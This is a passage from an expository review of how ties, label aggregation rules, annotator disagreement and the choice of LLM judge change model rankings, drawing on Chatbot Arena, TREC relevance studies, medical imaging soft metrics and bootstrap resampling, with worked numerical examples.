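In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a tie usually reflects something about the question, not that the two models are equally good. If so, there is less reason to count a tie as half a win. In three datasets from Chatbot Arena, 30–40% of votes were ties. Ties were 37% more likely on questions rated very easy than on others, and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, but hardly more likely when the two models had similar ratings.

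Tang and colleagues also tried ignoring ties when updating model ratings. Predictions of later votes, including ties, became 0.5% to 3% more accurate on average, depending on the rating system. Removing the same number of votes at random brought no such gain. This is a reasonable argument for dropping ties, although the study does not report whether the models' order changed.

Other researchers have found that ties carry some information about the models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) reports that ties are concentrated among closely matched models and that including them shrinks the estimated gaps between models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.8 million Arena votes and found that 44% of votes between versions of the same model were ties, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Two versions of a model often give similar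 answers, so a tie between them may reflect that similarity as well as an easy question.

The treatment of ties also affected how well Bradley–Terry scores fit the votes between these related models. When Bakshi and colleagues dropped ties, votes between versions of one model were as lopsided as if the gap between their scores had been 37% larger. When they counted ties as half a win, the figure was 19%. Correcting for this moved no model more than three places on the leaderboard, mostly because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. Both the corrected and uncorrected leaderboards kept ties, so comparing them does not test the effect of dropping ties.

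*Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) added artificial ties to comparisons of five models. When half of all outcomes were ties, the resulting rankings still had a correlation of 0.8 with rankings by average score. Five models are too few to show whether this would hold on a larger leaderboard.

### When a few votes decide first place

A rule that discards even a few votes can change which model ranks first. Huang and colleagues searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would have this effect. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another in first place. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. A surprising result moves a Bradley–Terry score more than an expected one, so a filter that removed unusual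 votes as likely mistakes could have changed the leader.

MT-Bench was far more robust: 92 of its 3,355 human votes had to be removed to change the ranking. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert annotators and carefully designed questions explain the difference. The search targets the most influential votes, so its results are weak evidence of what would happen if a few votes went missing at random. However, people trying to promote a model could choose such votes, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) shows that strategic voting can raise a model's rank.

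Even an accurate Bradley–Terry ranking can hide disagreement among users. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. Model a comes first, although 40% of users rank it last. A second set of users, whose favourites are all a, b or c, produces the same ranking. If users tried only the top three models, everyone in the second set would find their favourite, but 40% of the first set would miss all three of the models they like best.

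## Evidence from search engines and medical imaging

Search engine researchers have studied for decades whether changing the labels changes the ranking of systems. Their benchmarks, called test collections, contain a fixed set of documents, a list of search topics, and people's judgements of which documents are relevant to each topic. A system scores well if it puts relevant documents near the top of its results. Often only one person judges each topic, so researchers needed to know whether a different judge's labels would have changed the ranking.

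### Voorhees's study of relevance judgements

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) describes the classic test, first published in 1998. The US standards agency NIST ran it on collections from TREC, its series of search evaluations. In the main experiment, three assessors judged documents for each of 48 topics. According to *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025), the second and third assessors judged up to 200 documents the first had called relevant and a sample of 200 the first had not.

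The assessors often disagreed. When at least one of two assessors called a document relevant, both did only 42% to 49% of the time, depending on the pair. This share is called the overlap.

Picking one of the three assessors for each of the 48 topics gives 3⁴⁸ possible sets of judgements. Voorhees ranked the systems by mean average precision using different sets, and also using the union of the judgements (relevant if any assessor said so) and the intersection (relevant only if all did). Mean average precision is the share of relevant documents among the results down to each relevant document, averaged over relevant documents and then over topics.

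Scores changed with the choice of assessor, but the order of the systems mostly stayed the same. NIST's *Consistency*, a slide summarising the results, gives a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938 between rankings, so about 3% of pairs of systems changed order. (Parry and colleagues list 0.890 for the same study, perhaps because they used its results for a second collection.) Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, reports similarly high correlations with other topics, metrics and groups of assessors, and when a group's combined judgements replaced one person's.

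Only the last comparison changes the aggregation rule, since the others change the annotator, the topics or the metric. A separate NIST experiment gives figures for this kind of change. Three judges assessed each of 198 questions, and NIST's *Judgment Sets (“Qrels”)* lists four ways of combining their judgments: adjudication, strict majority, union and intersection. According to NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings*, rankings based on one judge per question had a mean tau of 0.963 with each other and 0.956 with the adjudicated ranking. Replacing a single judge with an adjudicated answer changed the ranking of systems about as much as replacing one judge with another.

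### Newer collections and newer judges

Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's study on 43 web queries from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track. They expected more disagreement, because the queries came without any description of what the searcher wanted and the judges used four grades of relevance instead of two. Eight search researchers regraded the passages, two for each query. Their overlap with the original judge was only 0.11 to 0.19 on four grades, but 0.45 to 0.48 when the grades were reduced to relevant and not relevant.

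The rankings were still similar. Tau with the official ranking averaged 0.879 when the new judges gave all the grades, and 0.897 when the sets mixed old and new grades. About 5% to 6% of pairs changed order.

Systems built on large language models changed rank more than the others. GPT-4o fell significantly when it reordered results from BM25, a keyword search method, but was steadier when it started from a neural system's results. Parry and colleagues suspect that developers have tuned newer systems to the official judgements, which researchers have reused for years. The evidence is mixed, because RankZephyr, a smaller model trained to imitate large language models, often rose under the new judgements.

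They also treated the new judges as a search system, ordering passages by the judges' grades and scoring that order against the official labels. The score was 0.76 when each passage took the lower of its two grades, 0.79 with the higher grade and 0.81 with the average. The best search systems score between 0.78 and 0.80, so the human judges rank below, among or above them depending on how the two grades are combined. However, the margins of error are at least 0.05, and the judges only had to order passages that someone had already graded.

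Crowd workers offer a cheaper source of judgements. *Mix and Match* (2018) combined their votes in two ways and compared the results with NIST's own assessments. On one collection, majority vote matched NIST on 65% of judgements and Dawid–Skene on 70%. On another, where the workers varied less in reliability, the figures were 80% and 81%. A gain of one to five points in label accuracy would probably reorder few systems, since the rankings moved little in Voorhees's study, where assessors disagreed far more than this.

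Researchers now run the same test on language models' judgements. *NormasTCU* (2026) ranked 15 search systems on a collection in Brazilian Portuguese. When language models supplied the judgements, tau with the reference ranking was between 0.79 and 0.87 on precision in the top ten results, so roughly 7 to 11 of the 105 pairs of systems changed order. By Voorhees's convention, two rankings are equivalent in practice if tau is at least 0.9 and noticeably different if it is below 0.8. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports values of 0.90 to 0.93 for an automated judge on two collections, but it uses different metrics, so the figures do not show that this judge is better.

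*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) cites Clarke and Dietz, who found that judgements from language models did not reliably identify the best systems even when the overall correlation was strong.

### Soft scores for medical images

Medical imaging researchers have reported more reversals. In 2018, Lena Maier-Hein and colleagues showed that rankings in biomedical image analysis competitions changed with the choice of annotator and how annotations were combined, and urged organisers to be open about uncertain labels. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025), Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues tested the effect of replacing hard labels with soft ones like those used in text classification.

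They worked with two metrics for models that score each image by how likely it is to show a condition. AUROC is the chance that a random positive image gets a higher score than a random negative one. Average precision (AP) is the metric Voorhees used, applied here to one list of images. Both normally need hard labels. The soft versions replace each label with pᵢ, the probability that image i is positive. With images sorted from the highest score to the lowest,

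soft AUROC = Σᵢ Σ_{j<i} pⱼ(1 − pᵢ) / (n⁺n⁻)

soft AP = Σᵢ Σ_{j≤i} pᵢpⱼ / (i × n⁺)

where n⁺ is the sum of all the pᵢ and n⁻ is the sum of all the (1 − pᵢ). If every pᵢ is 0 or 1, these are the ordinary metrics.

When AUROC is computed from vote shares, ranking image j above image i adds pⱼ(1 − pᵢ) to the score, and the opposite order adds pᵢ(1 − pⱼ), where p is an image's vote share. If pⱼ is larger, the correct order therefore adds more by pⱼ − pᵢ. Ordinary AUROC gives a pair full weight if the majority labels differ and none if they match, so using vote shares gives influence to images that share a majority label but differ in vote share.

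Suppose three radiologists examine four X-rays, and three, two, one and none of them see disease on X-rays 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| | Order, most to least suspicious | AUROC | Soft AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Model B | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Perfect order | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Model A makes one mistake, swapping X-rays 2 and 3, which have different majority labels but are only one vote apart. Model B makes two mistakes of the same size, but ordinary AUROC doesn't count either because each involves two X-rays with the same majority label. Even a perfect order scores only 0.86 on soft AUROC, which helps explain why soft scores tend to be lower and closer together.

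### Which rankings changed

Lionetti and colleagues used three image datasets with several annotations per image. ENHANCE contains skin lesions that student groups rated for asymmetry, border and colour. VinDr and CheXpert contain chest X-rays, with three annotations per image in VinDr and eight in CheXpert. They trained a linear classifier on the output of each of four unchanged image models that had been trained on ImageNet (VGG-16, ResNet-50, EfficientNet-b0 and ViT-base). The counts below come from their published scores.

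| Dataset | Tasks | New winner by AUROC | New winner by AP | Pairs reversed, both metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENHANCE | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 36 |
| VinDr | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 of 60 |
| CheXpert | 5 | 2 | 3 | 8 of 60 |

First place changed in nine of the 26 comparisons, and VGG-16 was the new winner in eight of them. On CheXpert's cardiomegaly task (detecting an enlarged heart), VGG-16 rose from third by AUROC to first. On VinDr, only the AUROC winner for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) changed. EfficientNet-b0 fell from first place with 0.958 to third with 0.903, while no other model's score moved by more than 0.011. Lionetti and colleagues describe winners changing on several VinDr tasks, but VGG-16 already led most of those under the ordinary metrics.

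That task also has the weakest link between ordinary and soft AUROC, with an R² of 0.465 (1 would mean that the two sets of scores lie on a straight line). The paper's table correctly lists this figure under VinDr's pneumothorax task, but its text attributes it to CheXpert's. Recalculating R² from the models' scores gives 0.46 for VinDr and 0.92 for CheXpert.

The ENHANCE results are harder to interpret because annotators rated lesions on a scale, and the soft label is their average rating. A lesion that everyone rates halfway up the scale gets a soft label of 0.5 despite perfect agreement, so the soft scores reflect the severity of the feature as well as disagreement about it. This probably also contributes to the low soft AP on the border task (about 0.26, compared with 0.78 for ordinary AP), because the AP of a random ordering roughly equals the average label.

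CleanPatrick, a fourth dataset, tests methods for finding faulty items in medical image collections. Its soft labels come from GLAD, the model that allows for item difficulty. The best method stayed first by AP on all three tasks. The evidence that another method, BHN, dropped in rank at finding label errors is weak. Lionetti and colleagues describe it as falling from second to near the bottom, but its soft AP of 0.002 was still tied for second to three decimal places.

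To test stability, the researchers redrew each image's annotations at random 1,000 times and compared the resulting rankings with the original. Soft AP gave significantly more stable rankings than ordinary AP on eight of nine tasks, but soft AUROC improved on ordinary AUROC on only three. On CheXpert's pneumothorax task, the results suggest that both soft metrics were less stable than the ordinary ones.

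### The CheXpert leaderboard

Four frozen models with a simple classifier are far from the best available, so the appendix also reports rescored results for ten systems from the CheXpert leaderboard on five conditions. First place changed on two conditions when systems were ranked by AUROC and on three when they were ranked by AP.

The largest shift was on cardiomegaly, where the AUROC leader, sensexdr, fell to sixth and hieupham rose from fourth to first. Sixteen of the 45 pairs changed order (tau = 0.29), but all ten systems had started within 0.018 AUROC of each other. On edema (fluid in the lungs), where the systems' AUROCs spanned 0.024, only three of the 42 untied pairs changed order, and the same three systems remained tied for first.

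Some of the rank changes under AP look like calculation errors. On cardiomegaly, sensexdr had the highest AUROC and the second-highest soft AP, but its ordinary AP was only 0.599, while every other system scored at least 0.840. On pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), ngango2 shows the same pattern, with an AP of 0.350 and a soft AP within 0.001 of the leader's. Four of the ten entries also have identical scores on three conditions, so the leaderboard contains fewer than ten independent systems.

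### Why divided items make comparisons unreliable

When experts disagree about how to label an image, the majority label may be of little use for judging which model is better. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain this in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* by comparing labelling to tossing a biased coin. If a share p of experts favours the majority label, another expert from the same group will match it with probability p. When experts split three to two, a new expert should score about 60%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

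They tested this on 500 CheXpert X-rays. Five radiologists supplied the majority labels, and three others took the same test as four AI models. Where the five split three to two, the other three averaged 63% accuracy across all conditions, close to the prediction. The figures below are for detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Vote among the five | X-rays | Other radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy |
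|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% |
| 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% |

The radiologists' lead shrinks from 26 points on the unanimous X-rays to five on the most divided ones. By F1, Gemini 3 leads the radiologists on the divided X-rays, 0.75 to 0.72. The order of two models can also change. Across conditions, Gemini 2.5 Pro looked better than Gemini 3 on three-to-two splits, but Gemini 3 was better on unanimous X-rays.

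Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of annotator agreement, which requires enough cases at each level. In their most striking example, cardiomegaly, Gemini 3's F1 is close to the radiologists' overall (0.66 against 0.68) but much lower on unanimous X-rays (0.35 against 0.70). Only about six of those 162 unanimous X-rays were positive, so a few errors could account for the drop.

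They also argue that soft labels do not solve the problem, but their formulas cover only accuracy and F1 against a majority label. Expected agreement and soft AUROC should reduce the influence of the least informative comparisons, although neither would show where a model fails.

### Why search rankings moved less

Part of the contrast comes from reporting, since search researchers usually report tau, while Lionetti and colleagues emphasise changes of winner. If both are measured by the share of pairs that changed order, the figure is 12% in Lionetti and colleagues' main comparison and roughly 3% to 6% in the search studies with human judges. The difference is real but smaller than "nine new winners in 26" suggests.

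A swap is also more likely to involve first place when there are few systems. Four models form three neighbouring pairs in the ranking, so if each pair is equally likely to swap, one swap in three changes the winner. With 30 systems, one in 29 would.

Changing the labels is also more likely to reorder systems whose scores are close. TREC evaluations often compare dozens of systems that use very different methods, from keyword matching to neural networks, and many pairs of these systems score too far apart for a change of judge to reverse their order. The ten CheXpert leaderboard systems had nearly equal scores on cardiomegaly, where their ranking changed most.

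Search collections also spread the effect of disagreement over many judgements. TREC-4 had only 48 topics, but assessors rejudged up to 400 documents for each. A medical test set, however, may contain few positive cases of a rare condition. On CheXpert's pneumothorax task, ordinary AUROC ranged from 0.145 to 0.760 across the four models. The lowest score is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which suggests that the scores depended on a handful of images.

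Voorhees replaced one set of hard labels with another and kept the metric fixed. Lionetti and colleagues kept the formulas but switched from hard to soft labels, which added pairs of images that ordinary AUROC ignores. Changing the metric does not always change the ranking much. When *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) scored TREC systems with a different metric on the same human judgements, tau with the original ranking stayed above 0.9 on all three collections.

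## Choosing which language model should act as judge

Researchers often use a language model as a judge to grade other models' answers, because having people grade every answer is slow and expensive. To choose the judge, they usually collect several human ratings for each answer in a small validation set, combine them by majority vote, and pick the candidate that matches the combined ratings most often. This procedure ranks models against reference labels, as a benchmark does, so changing the aggregation rule can change which judge ranks first. The choice of judge in turn affects the scores of every model it grades.

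### From the judge to the models it grades

Suppose people would accept a share π of a model's answers. If a judge passes a share s of the acceptable answers and a share f of the unacceptable ones, the model's measured pass rate is

sπ + f(1 − π)

Suppose people would accept 80% of model P's answers and 76% of model Q's. A judge that passes 95% of acceptable answers and 20% of unacceptable ones, for both models, would score P at 80% and Q at 77%. The gap shrinks from four points to three because it is multiplied by the difference between the two pass rates, 0.75, but P still ranks first. The order can change if the judge treats the two models differently. If it passes half of Q's unacceptable answers, perhaps because Q words them more confidently, Q scores 84% and overtakes P.

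A single agreement figure for the judge can hide this problem because it averages over answers from all the models. Margins of error may not reveal it either. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2026) points out that grading with judges alone implicitly accounts for sampling variability but ignores uncertainty about the judge's quality.

### Forced choice and response sets

Most human ratings are forced-choice, so each person must pick one option even if they think "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable readings of a comment. With a response set, the person instead marks every option they consider reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that forced choice can lead researchers to select the wrong judge. An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), was a smaller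 study with different results.

For one item, let θ be the share of raters who hold each response set and O the share who pick each option when forced to choose. The two are related by

O = Fθ

where the matrix F gives the chance that someone with a particular response set picks each option. On a yes/no question there are three response sets: yes only, no only, and both. If people who accept both answers pick "yes" with probability f, the equation becomes

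O(yes) = θ(yes only) + f × θ(both)

O(no) = θ(no only) + (1 − f) × θ(both)

Suppose 40% of raters say that a comment is toxic, and f is 0.2. All three rows below produce exactly that vote.

| Toxic only | Not toxic only | Both reasonable | Forced-choice vote for "toxic" | Raters who accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 35% | 40% | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| 30% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 80% |

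We cannot use the votes to tell these cases apart, even if f is known. The shares in θ add up to one, which leaves two unknowns, but there is only one independent equation. More raters would make the 40% more precise but would not help us choose between the rows. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without rater error, forced-choice votes identify the response sets only when the task is fully specified, meaning each possible response set has its own option. Here, that would require a "maybe" option and an instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

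### A different rule or a different question

Replacing majority vote with a soft label changes how researchers combine the ratings, while asking for response sets changes the ratings themselves. An example with three judges shows why these two changes can lead to different winners.

Suppose a validation set has 100 comments. All raters agree on 60 of them, and on each of the other 40, 40% of raters vote "toxic". On 20 of these divided comments, 80% of raters would accept "toxic" as reasonable, as in the last row above. On the other 20, only the 40% who voted "toxic" would accept it. Judges X, Y and Z each get 58 of the 60 clear comments right. Of the divided comments, X calls none toxic, Y calls only the first 20 toxic, and Z calls all 40 toxic.

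| Human reference | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 98 | 78 | 58 |
| Expected agreement | 82 | 78 | 74 |
| Quota of 40% for "toxic" | 58 | 78 | 98 |
| Response sets, "toxic" if at least half accept it | 78 | 98 | 78 |

The first three rows use the same votes, yet changing the rule moves Z from last place to first. None of these rules puts Y first, because the two groups of divided comments have identical vote shares and so receive the same reference label. Seeing what Y got right requires asking people a different question. Guerdan makes the same point on the paper's GitHub page about soft labels, which record how the votes split but not which other options each rater would have accepted.

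### Eleven rating tasks and nine judges

The final version of the study covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Guerdan and colleagues found that standard validation with forced-choice ratings selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. This is the largest gap they found, not the average. (The first version reported 34%, but for five models on one toxicity dataset.)

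A draft from August 2025, with eight models, describes the method in more detail. The tasks include rating the toxicity of online comments, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and checking summaries for relevance, coherence, factual consistency and fluency. Some items had as few as three human ratings and others had 100. Guerdan and colleagues sampled 200 items per task and asked each model for 10 forced-choice ratings and 10 response sets per item. They then ranked the judges by several measures of agreement with people:

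| Human reference | Measures of agreement |
|---|---|
| Majority label | Hit rate (the share of matches), Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha |
| Forced-choice vote shares | Cross-entropy, Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence, mean squared error |
| Options that enough raters accept | Coverage (whether the judge's answer is among them) |
| Share of raters who accept each option | Mean squared error |

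For each measure, they took the top-ranked judge and compared it with the judge that did best on a practical task. They used two such tasks, both of which count an item as positive (toxic, for example) if at least a share τ of responses include that option:

- Content filtering: how often the judge and the human raters make the same decision to allow or block an item.
- Prevalence estimation: how far the judge's share of positive items is from the human share.

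A judge can estimate the prevalence of toxic comments accurately and still filter them badly. If people consider 20 of 100 comments toxic, a judge that flags 10 of those and 10 harmless ones gets the prevalence exactly right but makes 20 wrong filtering decisions.

### How the order of judges changed

The judges differed widely in how they chose when several answers were reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues measured this with β, the probability that a judge would include the positive option in its response set, given that it picked the negative one when forced to choose. For summary fluency, β ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53. Two judges with the same view of which answers are reasonable can therefore give different forced-choice ratings, and the one that happens to choose among those answers as people do will look better.

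Mean squared error on response sets selected better judges than any other measure at every value of β for the human raters. The best measure based on vote shares did nearly as well until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Measures based on majority labels selected worse judges even when β was small.

In one example on Guerdan's GitHub page, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranks fourth by the standard method. The August draft gives another example from the fluency task, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet best estimated prevalence, the share of summaries that are fluent, but GPT-3.5 Turbo came first on one version of Kullback–Leibler divergence. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. But on SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Cohen's kappa and prevalence estimation favoured the same judge.

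Guerdan and colleagues also prove that two measures are guaranteed to rank every set of judges identically only if one always rises with the other. To prove this, they find an item on which the measures prefer different judges and consider a validation set made up entirely of that item. The proof shows that reversals are possible, and the experiments provide evidence that they happen on realistic data.

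Neither practical task involves ranking the models being graded, so the study gives stronger evidence about the choice of judge than about the leaderboards a judge would produce.

### How much of the effect comes from the question

The judges answered both kinds of question, but the people did not. The datasets contained only forced-choice ratings, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets. They assumed a value of β for the human raters, kept it the same for every item in a task, and repeated the analysis with different values. On a yes/no task, if a share v of raters voted "yes", the simulated share who accept "yes" is

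v + β(1 − v)

An item therefore counts as positive when v is at least (τ − β)/(1 − β). With τ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the cut-off is 29% of the votes, so an item needs three positive votes out of eight instead of four. For the human reference in these two practical tasks, the simulation is equivalent to lowering the quota on the original votes. It cannot reproduce the three-judge example, where items with identical votes have different response sets.

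Keeping β constant also has odd consequences. If β is 0.3, the formula implies that 30% of raters would accept "toxic" for a comment that nobody called toxic. If β is at least τ, every item counts as positive. A constant β is more plausible for the toxicity task than for items with an obvious answer, because the researchers deliberately picked comments that had divided people.

The fluency reversal separates the causes better because it appeared with the human β set to zero. At that setting, people's response sets are the same as their forced choices, so neither the human ratings nor the way they were combined can explain the reversal. The remaining causes are the different question put to the judges and the change of measure from Kullback–Leibler divergence to error in prevalence.

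Real response sets from people would be a stronger test, and collecting them may not require relabelling a whole dataset. In the August draft, a small sample of paired ratings (100 pairs in the main text, 200 in the appendix) was enough to select judges almost as well as full knowledge of β. Each pair consisted of a rater's forced choice and response set for an item. These pairs were also simulated with the same constant β, so more might be needed if real raters' habits vary from item to item.

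Response sets are also harder to collect when there are many options. A five-point scale has 31 possible response sets, and the summaries had only eight ratings each, so Guerdan and colleagues reduced the scale to two levels. Their advice for researchers with only forced-choice data is inconsistent. They recommend one direction of Kullback–Leibler divergence in the draft's main text but favour the other in an appendix figure caption, and Guerdan recommends Jensen–Shannon divergence on GitHub.

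That page also states that hastily collected response sets still rank judges reliably, because rater error affects only the human side. This is too strong, since the paper's own analysis shows that the order of the judges can reverse when human errors line up with the differences between them. For example, if hurried raters often overlook sarcasm, a judge that also overlooks it will score higher.

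### Comparing a judge with individual annotators

Another approach avoids combining the human labels at all. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a language model could replace one of the annotators. The test sets aside one annotator at a time and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining annotators. For annotator j, it calculates two shares:

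- ρᶠⱼ: how often the model does at least as well as the annotator.
- ρʰⱼ: how often the annotator does at least as well as the model.

Both shares include ties. The model beats annotator j if ρᶠⱼ is significantly higher than ρʰⱼ − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper and faster. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for expert annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. A model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. In their experiments with six models on ten datasets, some models passed on some datasets, and the result also depended on the prompt.

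Calderon and colleagues compare judges by averaging ρᶠⱼ over the annotators. This can rank judges differently than agreement with the majority label does. Suppose three annotators label 100 comments as toxic or not, and they all agree on 60 and split two to one on the other 40.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority on unanimous comments | 50 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Matches the majority on split comments | 36 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
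| Agreement with majority labels | 86% | 83% |
| Average ρᶠ | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Judge B overtakes judge A because the split comments no longer distinguish them. If the test sets aside one of the two annotators in the majority, the remaining two disagree, so any answer the judge gives matches exactly one of them, and the judge ties with the annotator set aside. If the test sets aside the dissenter, the judge either matches both remaining annotators or matches neither and ties with the dissenter. The judge never does worse than the annotator set aside, so it gets full credit on every split comment, whatever it answers.

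The pass-or-fail test does give split comments some influence, because ρʰ falls when the judge sides with the majority against a dissenter. Averaged over the three annotators, the difference between ρᶠ and ρʰ gives a split comment a third of the weight of a unanimous one. Expected agreement also gives it a third, so the two measures would rank any set of judges identically in this design. The rankings could differ with more annotators or more labels.

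The choice of annotators still matters because a judge that leans towards crowd workers, like those in *Whose Gold?*, would qualify more easily as a replacement for a crowd worker than for an expert. If each annotator had to pick one option, the test also provides no more information than majority vote about which other answers they would have accepted.

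## Separating the effect of the rule from sampling noise

A new aggregation rule might put model B ahead of model A on one set of comments but not on another. The reversal on the first set follows directly from its labels and the models' predictions. Whether it would happen again with new comments or new annotators is a statistical question, and a small test set may not be enough to answer it.

### The paired bootstrap

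The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty by drawing new test sets from the existing one. The paired version uses the same draw for both rules:

1. Draw as many items as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Score and rank the models on these items with the first rule's labels.
3. Score and rank them on the same items with the second rule's labels.
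4. Count the pairs of models that the two rules put in opposite orders, and record how much the gap between each pair changed.
5. Repeat about 1,000 times.

The count of reversals needs a baseline, which is how often changing only the items reverses the order that a single rule gives the models on the full test set.

In the earlier example with 1,000 items, A led B by 820 to 812 under majority vote and trailed by 814 to 818 under the new rule. Suppose the two models disagree on 100 of the items. Each lead then has a standard error of about 10 items, and a normal approximation gives these results:

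| Event | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Majority vote reverses its own order | 21% |
| The new rule reverses its own order | 34% |
| The two rules disagree on the same drawn items | 47% |
| The two rules disagree on separately drawn items | 59% |

Separate draws would exaggerate the effect of the rule, because some of the reversals would come from differences between the sampled items. Even in the paired version, we can't conclude from the 47% that the new rule generally favours B. The rule cut A's lead by 12 items, with a standard error of about nine, so the 95% interval for the change in A's lead runs from a loss of 30 items to a gain of six. A rule that favoured neither model could have produced this reversal by chance.

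The choice of resampling method also affects the estimated p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (Wein, Homan and colleagues, 2023) compared the accuracy of these estimates across six methods, using simulated tests with 1,000 items and five ratings per item. For two very similar models, redrawing the items and keeping all five ratings gave an error of 0.002 with the most favourable metric. Keeping only the first rating gave an error of 0.063, which is larger than the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

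### Resampling annotators

To see what would happen with different annotators, researchers have to redraw the annotators as well as the items, and they should keep each person's labels together. A strict annotator is strict on every item, so that person's influence doesn't average out as the test set grows. Drawing votes separately for each item hides that influence.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the difference on two datasets. In DICES, the same 123 people rated all 350 chatbot conversations. In the Stanford toxicity dataset, the same raters labelled batches of 20 comments. The researchers compared an artificial model that answered as the raters did with a copy in which they had randomly changed 30% of the answers. These figures are for accuracy against the most popular label:

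| Dataset | Measure | Raters drawn separately for each item | Same raters kept across items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | p-value with 5,000 ratings | 0.019 | 0.045 |
| Toxicity | Ratings needed for p < 0.05 | 500 | 2,500 |

Pandita and colleagues tried only nine budgets, so the fivefold increase is approximate. When they changed 20% of the answers instead of 30%, even 50,000 ratings were not enough on DICES with the same raters kept across items.

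Drawing annotators with replacement can also distort some aggregation rules. If five people label a comment and split three to two, redrawing the five votes reverses the majority 32% of the time, which reasonably reflects how uncertain the label is. But under the rule "offensive if anyone says so", a comment with one "offensive" vote loses it in 33% of draws, while a comment with none can never gain one. Resampling therefore tends to label fewer comments offensive than the rule does on the original votes.

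Sampling annotators with replacement causes a different problem for Dawid–Skene, because an annotator drawn twice agrees perfectly with the copy and so looks more accurate. Bonagiri and colleagues measured the stability of Dawid–Skene rankings using random subsets of annotators without repeats, which avoids the copies. However, the results then apply to a smaller panel than the benchmark's.

### Why "at least one model moved" is weak evidence

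The chance that some pair of models swaps places grows with the number of models. Even with only six models, at least one changed rank in 28% of Jha's draws when the comparisons were resampled. On a leaderboard of 50 models, almost any new rule could therefore "change the ranking", including one that relabelled a few comments at random.

The size of the change is more useful, provided there is a baseline to compare it with. Suppose a new rule changes the ranks of 14 of 50 models. If redrawing the items under majority vote changes 30 ranks on average, the exact ranks of most models were already uncertain. If redrawing changes only two, the rule affects the ranking far more than the choice of items does. Interpreting tau requires the same comparison.

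### When imperfect labels preserve the order

More data reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't always bring the ranking closer to the one that perfect labels would give. As noted earlier, it does if every item has the same chance e of a wrong label and those errors are unrelated to the models' errors. With two possible labels, a model whose true accuracy is a gets a point in two cases:

- The model and the label are both right, with probability a(1 − e).
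- The model and the label are both wrong, with probability (1 − a)e.

Adding the two gives

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e)a

If the label error rate e is below 0.5, measured accuracy rises with true accuracy, so with enough items the models are ranked correctly. When 30% of labels are wrong, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 66% and 62%. At e = 0.5 every model scores 50%, and above that the order reverses.

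The ranking can be wrong even with unlimited data if some items have noisier labels than others. Suppose only model A is right on 12% of items and only model B is right on 8%, so A's true lead is four points. A single annotator labels the first group correctly only 60% of the time because those items are difficult, but labels the easier second group correctly 90% of the time. For each group, the table shows the points that correct labels give to the model that is right, minus the points that wrong labels give to the other model.

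| Reference | A's items | B's items | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 12.0 | 8.0 | A by 4.0 |
| One label per item | 2.4 | 6.4 | B by 4.0 |
| Majority of five | 4.4 | 7.9 | B by 3.5 |
| Majority of 23 | 8.1 | 8.0 | A by 0.1 |

Collecting more items with one label each would only make B's lead more certain. With enough items, accuracy against single labels equals expected agreement with a random annotator, so it gives less weight to items on which annotators disagree. A benchmark maker who wants the majority's answer would need 23 annotators per item to put A first, but B's lead is correct if the goal is to measure how often people would agree with each model.

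### One label on more items

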